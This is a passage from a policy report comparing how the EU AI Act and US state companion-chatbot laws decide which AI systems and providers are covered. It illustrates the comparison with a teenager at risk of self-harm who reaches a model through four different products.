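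The drafting also shows one way to regulate a system with good and bad uses. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so a business that makes lawful pictures with a badly protected image generator does not break it.

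The provider can choose where to put the safeguards. The omnibus mentions some in the model (cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse) and others around it (filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse). Companies may still develop the underlying capability. Their legal duties depend partly on whether they run the system themselves or publish it openly. The Act has no similar ban on systems that encourage self-harm, although legislators could have drafted one in much the same way.

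### High-risk uses

Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's official online text, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be "intended to be used as a safety component of a product", or may itself be a product, where that product both falls under an EU safety law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party safety assessment. These laws cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which the National Law Review says includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

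A system with a use listed in Annex III is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting how well they would do a job.

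The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy and robustness. The omnibus describes these requirements as addressing, among other things, bias and "unpredictable model behaviour". They mostly specify a process for finding and addressing ways the system might go wrong, and few specify any particular behaviour.

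### Intended purpose

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's own materials determine this purpose, so providers to some extent classify their own products. If two vendors sell the same assistant and one advertises it for screening job applicants while the other rules out that use, only the first has clearly sold a high-risk system.

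How far a general-purpose assistant can stay outside the high-risk tier is disputed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the assistant as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed assistants, and notes that many providers explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. To stay outside the tier, a provider must therefore exclude high-risk uses in its contracts, documentation and advertising.

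The draft isn't binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the draft, a broad assistant counts as high-risk "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. But the Act treats some foreseeable uses as misuse, outside the intended purpose, so a provider whose brochure never mentioned recruitment could argue that it had not specified recruitment as a use. The Commission's reading has a good practical justification, since a provider could otherwise earn money from recruiters and avoid the duties by staying vague. Under either reading, a provider that clearly and sincerely excludes high-risk uses can probably keep its general assistant outside the high-risk tier.

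This makes the terms of use commercially important. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Clifford Chance lawyer Savova says the most advanced business customers already look at the acceptable-use policy when they negotiate a licence. A customer may prefer a slightly worse assistant whose provider permits its use in recruitment, because that provider would then bear most of the regulatory burden.

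### Systems that talk to people

Article 50 applies to systems in any sector. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains that deployers must tell people about deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features.

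Under the EU AI Act, the provider of the finished system has the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine. A toy maker that rents a model and sells the toy under its own name can't leave this duty to the model's developer. The provider doesn't have to rely on the model to make the disclosure, and a notice at the start of the conversation seems to be enough, even if the model insists an hour later that it is human. A regulator could reasonably argue that a false denial cancels the notice, but this is harder to argue because the Act has no rule about how a system must answer when asked whether it is human.

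### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

Articles 51 to 55 apply to models rather than systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* clarify which models count as general-purpose. According to the Commission's summary, a model counts if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

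The developer must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. None of these is an alignment requirement, although the information might help an operator notice that a model treats users badly.

Models with *systemic risk* face an extra tier of duties. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The threshold is therefore less rigid than California's, where the amount of training compute alone determines whether a model is covered. It is also ten times lower, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but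 isn't a frontier model in California. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, but this doesn't establish whether they belong to the EU's extra tier.

Developers in this tier must evaluate their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties could cover everyday behaviour, depending on what counts as a systemic risk. The European Commission's text of the definitions includes foreseeable harm to public health that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". A popular model that answers suicidal teenagers badly in thousands of products fits that description fairly well. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can mishandle a crisis just as easily. A developer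 could therefore reasonably argue that its assessment need not cover this failure.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Because high-risk status depends on purpose, a customer can create a high-risk system out of one that wasn't. The European Commission's *Article 25* deals with this by moving the provider's duties to another company in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk.
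- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its safety assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to AI products because companies change them all the time, often because the underlying model has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modifications.

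After the switch, the original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help its successor. The omnibus specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. It also added a fine for refusing. But the original company does not have to provide this help if it "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that excludes high-risk uses therefore avoids both the high-risk tier and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

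Article 25 applies only to high-risk systems. A company that turns a polite office assistant into a flirtatious companion has drastically changed its purpose, but the article doesn't apply because companionship isn't on the Annex III list. The company may still be the provider of a system in the ordinary way, because it has built a product and put its own name on it.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

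Customers can also change the model itself through extra training, known as fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, a customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted in PYMNTS). As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the customer and the original provider may then both have duties.

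Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit for fine-tuning is 2 × 10^25. The homework company trains the model further on school textbooks, which takes 3 × 10^21 operations. The limit is nearly 7,000 times higher, so the company isn't a model provider. A large technology company that spends 2.5 × 10^25 operations on retraining the same model is a model provider because it exceeds the limit.

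Many customers won't know how much computation the developer used, because developers often keep that figure private. For these customers, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. As a result, a customer that fine-tunes the model above with 5 × 10^24 operations is below the limit if it knows the developer's figure, but above the limit if it has no way of knowing it.

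A bigger problem is that the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little computation, and so, presumably, can training it to stop responding gently to people in distress. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a damaging change below it had significantly increased systemic risk. It would have a harder case if the change merely made the model unkind. The main legal responsibility would then be at the system level, where the Act has few rules about kindness.

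### From drafting emails to ranking applicants

For example, a furniture retailer subscribes to a general assistant that a software vendor built on a developer's model. At first, the staff use it to draft emails.

Article 5 isn't relevant here, and email isn't on the Annex III list. Under Article 50, the vendor must make sure the staff know they are using AI, if that isn't obvious, and must mark the generated text unless the assistant is only doing standard editing. A customer who gets an email that an employee has checked and sent isn't interacting with the assistant. If the assistant answered customers by itself, it would have to be clear to them that they were dealing with AI. The developer must still meet its documentation and other model duties, whatever the retailer does.

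Then a manager uploads two hundred job applications and asks the assistant to rank them. The weights, interface and system prompt haven't changed. Recruitment is a high-risk use under Annex III, though ordinary ranking isn't banned and the developer's duties stay the same. The exception for preparatory tasks doesn't apply, even if the manager makes the final decision, because ranking applicants by their personal qualities is profiling, which the exception doesn't cover.

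Which company owes the provider's duties depends on what the vendor wrote.

| The vendor's materials | Provider of the high-risk system | The retailer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise the assistant for recruitment | The vendor | Deployer |
| Present it as useful for everything and exclude nothing | The vendor, according to the draft guidelines | Deployer |
| Exclude recruitment clearly and consistently | The retailer, if it has changed the intended purpose | Provider and deployer |

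In the last row, the retailer would have to assess the risks, write technical documentation and demonstrate compliance for software it didn't build. Because the vendor excluded high-risk uses, it would owe the retailer no help under the usual cooperation rule. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on information and technical access with whoever supplied its AI. That paragraph has no exception for vendors that excluded high-risk uses, so the retailer might rely on it, but a vendor would probably have little reason to sign such an agreement with a customer who is breaking its terms.

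It is also unclear whether a manager who uses a system to rank job applicants for one afternoon has changed its purpose or simply misused it. A company that set up a permanent hiring tool and told its staff to use it would much more clearly have changed the purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

### What applies in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties in that example is in force yet. The omnibus postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. The timetable below combines dates from the omnibus and the Commission's guidance.

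| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5 bans | February 2, 2025; the two new bans on sexual material from December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Article 50 disclosure | August 2, 2026; for generators already on the market by then, the marking duty from December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
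| High-risk products under Annex I | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

The bans, disclosure duties and model duties apply now, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet. Article 25 is also postponed because it is in the chapter on high-risk systems. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the model duties, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Sorbonne copy of the Commission's page.

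The rules for enforcing the bans took effect on August 2, 2026, eighteen months after the bans themselves, according to a European Commission report. Countries were still choosing their authorities when the report was written. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches.

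The delay may last longer for some products than the dates suggest. A high-risk system already on the market before its start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless of design changes. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change.

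### The girl on four routes

Suppose the 14-year-old who tells an AI she is thinking of harming herself lives in the EU. The developer has the same duties for the model whichever route she uses to reach it. The provider of the system she is using has the other duties, which vary by route as follows.

| Route | Provider of the system | Applies now | Might apply later | Who enforces the system rules |
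|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat app | Developer | Bans, disclosure | High-risk duties, if the developer markets the app for everything | AI Office |
| Assistant in a messaging app | Messaging company | Bans, disclosure | The same, if the company markets the assistant that way | AI Office if the app is a very large online platform, otherwise a national authority |
| Homework tool | Education company | Bans, disclosure | High-risk duties for education from December 2027, if it marks work or steers learning | National authority |
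| Talking toy | Toy maker | Bans, disclosure | High-risk duties for products from August 2028, if the toy qualifies | National authority |

As of December 2026, nothing in the Act specifies how any of these products must answer her. The disclosure rule only ensures that she knows she is talking to a machine. The ban on exploiting a child's age is stronger, and it would apply if a company built a product that used her loneliness to keep her talking and this was likely to seriously harm her. But the most common failures, such as missing the warning signs or giving a helpline number from the wrong country, usually don't exploit anyone, so the ban doesn't cover them.

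On the first route, the draft guidelines would treat the app as high-risk if the developer promotes it for every purpose and doesn't exclude uses such as hiring. From December 2027, the developer would need a risk-management process that considers whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18. Oddly, the girl would benefit from a duty that arose because the same app can rank job applicants. A companion app that only acts as a friend has no high-risk use, so its provider would owe her less.

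The messaging company may also have duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. If its app is a very large online platform under that law, the company must already assess and reduce certain risks to its users, including risks to minors. The omnibus makes that assessment the starting point for examining an AI system inside such a platform. The assessment may well be more useful to this girl than anything in the AI Act, but a small messaging app with the same assistant wouldn't have to do one.

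Under the EU AI Act, a homework tool is probably high-risk if it marks a pupil's essays or uses her results to decide what she learns next, but probably not if it only explains algebra. The provider of a high-risk tool would have to consider its effects on children. The Act also bans inferring emotions in education, so the school, as a deployer, can't use software that listens for distress in pupils' voices unless it can rely on an exception for medical or safety reasons. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data, such as a voice or face, so a tool that looks for warning signs in what pupils type is much less likely to fall under the ban.

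Whether the toy is high-risk is the hardest of these questions. The omnibus excludes AI that a product uses only for convenience or user assistance unrelated to safety, but it still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A voice that urged a child to hurt herself would seem to meet that description. But the toy is high-risk only if the law also requires a third-party assessment of it. A toy with a wireless connection may need one as radio equipment, but under the omnibus an assessment required solely because of radio interference doesn't count. The requirement would then have to come from the toy-safety rules, which let many makers assess their own products if they follow official standards, and it isn't clear how the third-party condition applies to those makers. If the toy is high-risk, its maker will have until August 2028 to comply, and an older toy with an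 unchanged design may never have to.

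## How do US state laws decide which chatbots are covered?

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the laws of twelve US states specify, at least in outline, how a chatbot must answer messages about self-harm like the 14-year-old's. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), all twelve require a procedure for detecting such messages and referring the user to a crisis service. They also require the company to tell users that they are talking to AI, and Washington's law adds that a chatbot may not expressly claim to be human. But the girl benefits only if her chatbot fits her state's definition of a covered chatbot, and the definitions vary a lot.

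The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. This count of twelve states dates from September 1, 2026. California and New York have since enacted stricter laws, but both were already counted. Other counts differ because people disagree about what a chatbot law is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, none of which is among the twelve, among the states that enacted one in 2025. Tobey and colleagues separately count at least eight state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, including laws in Maine and Utah.

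Many more bills are pending or have failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, up from 98 in 34 states at an earlier count. Of those 98, Democrats introduced 53 percent and Republicans 46 percent. In February, Gluck and Fryc's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) sorted the bills by eleven types of definition, some broad enough to include old customer-service programs that follow a script. Four tests matter most here: what a chatbot can do, how it behaves, what its maker intended, and whether the public can converse with it.

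### What the chatbot is capable of

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers any *companion chatbot*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines this as an AI system that people can use in ordinary language and that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having humanlike features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

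California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by what it is "capable" of doing. As ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) points out, the chatbot doesn't have to be designed for companionship. Suppose a company sells an assistant for writing code and planning holidays, and a user asks it to be her best friend. If it plays along and remembers her the next day, it fits the definition, whatever the company intended. SB 243 therefore covers general assistants that were never marketed as companions.

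How many chatbots the law covers depends on what "multiple interactions" means. ZwillGen's 2025 article treats a system that can handle several turns of conversation as likely to qualify, which would include most general-purpose chatbots. Two of the firm's lawyers, Eichen and Leong, read the same words more narrowly in *Adam's Law* (2026). They think the chatbot must be able to recall a user's past interactions, and conclude that the definition probably includes "some" general-purpose chatbots. A talking toy that forgets everything when a child switches it off could be covered under the broader reading but not the narrower one. The narrower reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning, since most people would call one long conversation a single interaction. But it would let an operator avoid the law by removing the chatbot's memory, even though a user in crisis would still need a careful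 reply.

The duties under SB 243 are fairly light, which probably made the broad definition easier to accept. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and from July 2027 it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association came to support the bill after amendments because it no longer saw an "overbroad ban on AI products". Child safety advocates withdrew their support because they thought the same amendments conceded too much.

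### How the chatbot behaves

New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Its definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by doing all of the following:

- It keeps information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation and encourage the user to continue.
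- It asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct response.
- It keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law firm Manatt calls this definition broad in *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. It covers friendship as well as romance, but the condition about emotional questions narrows it considerably. A typical general assistant remembers its users and will discuss a break-up for as long as they like, but it may never open a conversation by asking whether someone is still feeling sad. An assistant that never does this falls outside the 2025 law, including the part about detecting suicidal messages.

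An operator can therefore leave the law's scope by instructing its model not to ask about feelings unprompted. Legislators might be happy with that, because unprompted emotional questions are one way a chatbot draws people in. Unfortunately it also releases the operator from the crisis protocol, which has nothing to do with who raised the subject. (The words "designed to" give operators another argument, about purpose, so the test isn't purely about behaviour.)

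### What the chatbot is for

By contrast, the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, has a companion definition that Gluck and Fryc summarise as covering chatbots designed or marketed to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships. This clearly includes an app marketed as a virtual girlfriend. It may not include a general assistant, even if many teenagers confide in it, because its developer advertises it for homework and email.

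As with intended purpose in the EU, a company's own marketing partly determines whether the law applies to it. The word "designed" also lets a regulator use other evidence. If the regulator could obtain internal documents showing that the developer had trained its assistant to seem affectionate so that users would come back, it could argue that simulating a relationship was part of the design.

On the other hand, a test based on intent is more predictable for honest companies. The maker of a spreadsheet helper knows that it isn't selling a companion, so it doesn't need to worry that the companion rules will apply because some users treat the product as one. The GUARD Act also has a wider category of chatbots, which Gluck and Fryc describe as systems that accept open-ended input and produce content that isn't predetermined. A general assistant could belong to that category without being a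 companion, so its developer would avoid only the rules specific to companions.

### Whether the public can converse with it

According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. These laws do not require a relationship. Eichen and Leong say Colorado's act, House Bill 26-1263, applies to publicly available conversational services. Gluck and Fryc likewise place a Nebraska bill, LB 1185, among those that define chatbots by whether the general public can access them.

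This test is the easiest to apply because anyone can check whether a program holds a conversation and whether the public can open it, without arguing about social needs or reading a company's emails. It leaves very little doubt that general assistants in open apps are covered. It also covers so many other programs that legislators have to add exemptions, for instance for bots that only discuss one topic.

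The definition's weak point is the requirement, in some laws, that the chatbot be available to the public. The homework company sells its tool to schools, and only pupils with a school login can use it, so a court might well decide that it is not publicly available. The definition would then cover the developer's open app but not the homework tool.

Two bills in Gluck and Fryc's survey, Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083, would instead have covered chatbots that gave humanlike responses, were likely to be used by minors, and met a threshold of a million monthly users. This would focus regulators on the products that reach the most children, but it would exclude a toy with five thousand owners, however badly it behaved.

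### California's Adam's Law

California's second companion chatbot law keeps the definition from SB 243 but imposes far heavier duties. Governor Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 1119 or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

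The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. Most of the duties start on July 1, 2027 and concern only operators that allow children to use their chatbots. (An operator must either determine its users' ages or give everybody the protections meant for children.)

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must carry out a *risk assessment*. This has to evaluate the chatbot for four kinds of harm to children:

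- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The operator must describe how it tested for these harms. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no tests of its own. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it found, and keep a record of those steps.

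An update counts as a substantial modification if it "materially changes its functionality or performance". This could be a problem for operators that rent their models. If the developer replaces the model inside the talking toy with a newer one, the toy may answer children quite differently, and the toy maker may have to give the state a new risk assessment for a change it didn't make. A careful toy maker would want a contract that gives it notice of a new model and time to test it.

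The law also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour when the user is a child. These include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging the child from telling an adult about a safety concern. By default, a child can use the operator's chatbots for at most one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change those limits.

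Adam's Law also requires the operator to refer the girl to a crisis service. If the operator determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to hers (unless that would put her in serious danger) or connect her directly to a helpline. The statute gives operators this choice, although Lecher's news report describes the parental alert as mandatory. The choice matters on the toy and homework routes, where there may be no linked parent to notify.

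Independent audits come later. An outside auditor must examine whether the operator has policies that meet the law's requirements and whether it has followed them. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot becomes public if that is later, and another is due every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows that the risk to children has increased. The attorney general gets a summary of each report and can demand the full version for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary. (The act contains two versions of the audit section, and the fate of a separate bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies. The timetable is the same in both.)

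Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records a complaint from the American Innovators Network that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, which the delay presumably addresses in part. However, auditors will therefore start with the large companies that already have safety teams. The toy maker still has to assess its own product from 2027, but nobody has to audit the result until 2032.

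Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over failures in the main safeguards.

### New York's twelve banned features

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of Adam's Law takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), regulates the "covered AI companion", a generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs".

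Although the name suggests companionship, the definition covers almost any modern chatbot, including a homework tool that only explains algebra. The system doesn't need humanlike features, the ability to meet social needs, or any memory of its users. The original version of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051*, used the more accurate term "advanced chatbot".

The law prohibits operators from providing "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. A feature is unsafe if it does any of the following at any point in a conversation.

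| Clause | Banned feature |
|---|---|
| (a) | Suggests that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions |
| (b) | States or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure |
| (c) | Presents output as the chatbot's own opinions or as an emotional appeal |
| (d) | Flatters the user or is sycophantic |
| (e) | Raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response |
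| (f) | Uses health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago |
| (g) | Deceives minors about the chatbot being mechanical and not sentient |
| (h) | Simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
| (i) | Endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
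| (j) | Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults |
| (k) | Puts user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails |
| (l) | Produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |

Clauses (i), (j) and (l) ban things that hardly any legitimate operator would want in a children's product, so applying them to every chatbot does little harm. Clauses (a) to (f) are more doubtful outside companion apps. A history tool that lets pupils interview Abraham Lincoln seems to violate (a), because it presents itself as a human character. A homework tool that calls itself the pupil's tutor may violate (b). If a pupil asks whether her essay is any good, the tool has to answer without appearing to give an opinion.

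California's equivalent rules have more qualifications. Adam's Law restricts praise only if it is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", while New York's clause on flattery has no threshold. California also requires reasonable measures to prevent bad outputs. New York bans features that generate them, so a single lapse there could in principle be a violation even if the operator had tested carefully. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and wondered "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue rules to clarify this.

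Clause (f) could make the girl less safe. Suppose she mentions self-harm on Monday and comes back on Tuesday to ask which household medicines are dangerous. Monday's conversation is the best reason to treat the question as a warning sign, but the chatbot is not allowed to use information about her mental health from a previous session. California avoids this problem by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of conversational memory, but New York's text has no such exception.

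S9051B also doesn't require chatbots to offer her a helpline. That duty comes from the 2025 law, which remains in place with its narrower definition. A general assistant that never raises feelings unprompted may therefore be subject to all twelve bans in New York, including the one on encouraging her to hurt herself, but not to the crisis protocol. Neither law would then clearly require it to tell her where to get help.

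Only the attorney general can bring a case under S9051B's enforcement sections. Civil penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order an operator to pay damages, give up its profits, or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Companies can't avoid liability by putting a waiver in their terms of service. If affiliated companies structured themselves to escape liability, a court can hold all of them responsible.

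### Connecticut's rule on foreseeable capability

California's SB 243 uses a chatbot's capabilities to decide whether the law covers it, and the operator of a covered chatbot can comply by taking the required precautions. In Connecticut, a chatbot's capabilities can make it unlawful to offer the product to minors at all. Tobey and colleagues report that this applies to companion bots when it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The list of these interactions is longer than in other states and includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions.

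The difference matters when safeguards are good but imperfect. Suppose tests show that the homework tool produces a forbidden reply in one of every 100,000 conversations, and minors hold 300,000 conversations with it every day. The company should expect about three forbidden replies a day. Under a rule about reasonable measures, it has a good defence if it tested the product properly, fixed what it could and kept watching for failures. Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules that would make this kind of effort a factor, along with how effective the available safeguards are. Under a literal reading of Connecticut's rule, the company's own test results are evidence that it could foresee the harm.

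A California bill, AB 1064, would have barred offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms. A general-purpose model can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough, so the strictest interpretation of such a rule would keep nearly every product built on one away from minors, though courts may not read it so literally. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because its prohibitions might amount to a ban on children using conversational bots. Gluck and Fryc class AB 1064's definition with New York's behavioural one, which leaves out many general assistants. Connecticut has combined a similar prohibition with a definition based on conversation, so Newsom's objection is stronger there.

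Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's law is also the only one of the twelve without an exception for chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. But they don't list Hawaii among the states with the broader conversational wording, so its law presumably covers only bots with humanlike features that can sustain a relationship. If so, a bank's help bot that answers questions about overdrafts and doesn't remember the customer would fall outside the definition and need no exception, though one with a name, a cheerful personality and a memory of past chats might be covered.

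### The operator is responsible, whoever made the model

Nearly all of these laws bind the operator. SB 243 applies to a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users, Adam's Law to a person who makes the chatbot itself available, and S9051B to a business that provides a covered AI companion to a user. It makes no difference whether the operator trained the model, rented it or downloaded the weights. The laws regulate developers only when they run their own chatbots, though news reports often say that the laws regulate "developers" without this qualification.

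New York's text makes it hard to argue that a developer selling API access is also indirectly making a chatbot available. The first version of the bill would have covered anyone who "directly or indirectly" provided a chatbot, but the final definition omits those words. The final text also excludes anyone acting as an operator from its definition of a covered user, so a toy maker that buys API access doesn't count as the developer's user. The child who talks to the toy does count, but the toy maker is the one providing her with the chatbot.

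Unlike California's frontier law, these laws apply even to a small start-up from the day it offers a chatbot. But they don't require a developer that only rents out its model to correct a harmful tendency in training, and supporters of model rules object to this gap.

### Are the definitions too broad?

The Business Council of New York State called S9051B's definition of a chatbot overly broad. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), it argued in a May memo that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, replied that legislators had to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's and could not keep telling parents "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously". The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

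Bores's reply explains why New York should regulate chatbots, but not why it needs a definition that includes an algebra tutor. His example still supports a broad definition, because Raine's family blames ChatGPT, which is a general assistant and not an app sold as a companion. A law limited to products designed or marketed for companionship could easily have failed to cover the case that legislators kept citing.

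The council's objection is strongest against the bans aimed at chatbots that act as friends, such as the bans on fictional characters and on opinions. New York could have used a narrower definition for these bans and kept the wide one for the rest. In California, industry criticised the duties more than the definition. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended requirements it considered overly prescriptive and burdensome.

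### The tests on the girl's four routes

Some of the results for the girl depend on product details, so the table is based on these assumptions. The developer's app and the messaging assistant both remember their users and will act as a friend on request, but rarely raise feelings unprompted. The homework tool is available only through schools, and its system prompt limits it to schoolwork. Shops sell the toy to anyone as a child's new best friend, and it remembers its owner and asks how she is feeling. Exemptions are not included in the table.

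| Test | Developer's chat app | Assistant in a messaging app | Homework tool | Talking toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (California's SB 243 and Adam's Law) | Yes | Yes | Probably not, unless she can get it to chat about her life | Yes; doubtful if it had no memory |
| Behaviour (New York's 2025 law) | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Design or marketing (GUARD Act's companion definition) | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
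| Public access and conversation (Colorado) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because of the school login | Probably |
| Ongoing, adaptive responses (New York's S9051B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

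## How do China, South Korea, the UK and Australia draw the line?

Like Colorado, China draws the line at public access, but it imposes far broader duties and has added separate rules for companion chatbots. South Korea sorts companies by their role in supplying AI. The UK's main law covers services where people can come across one another's content, which left many chatbots out. Australia's codes apply according to what material a service can produce.

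### China's rules for public services

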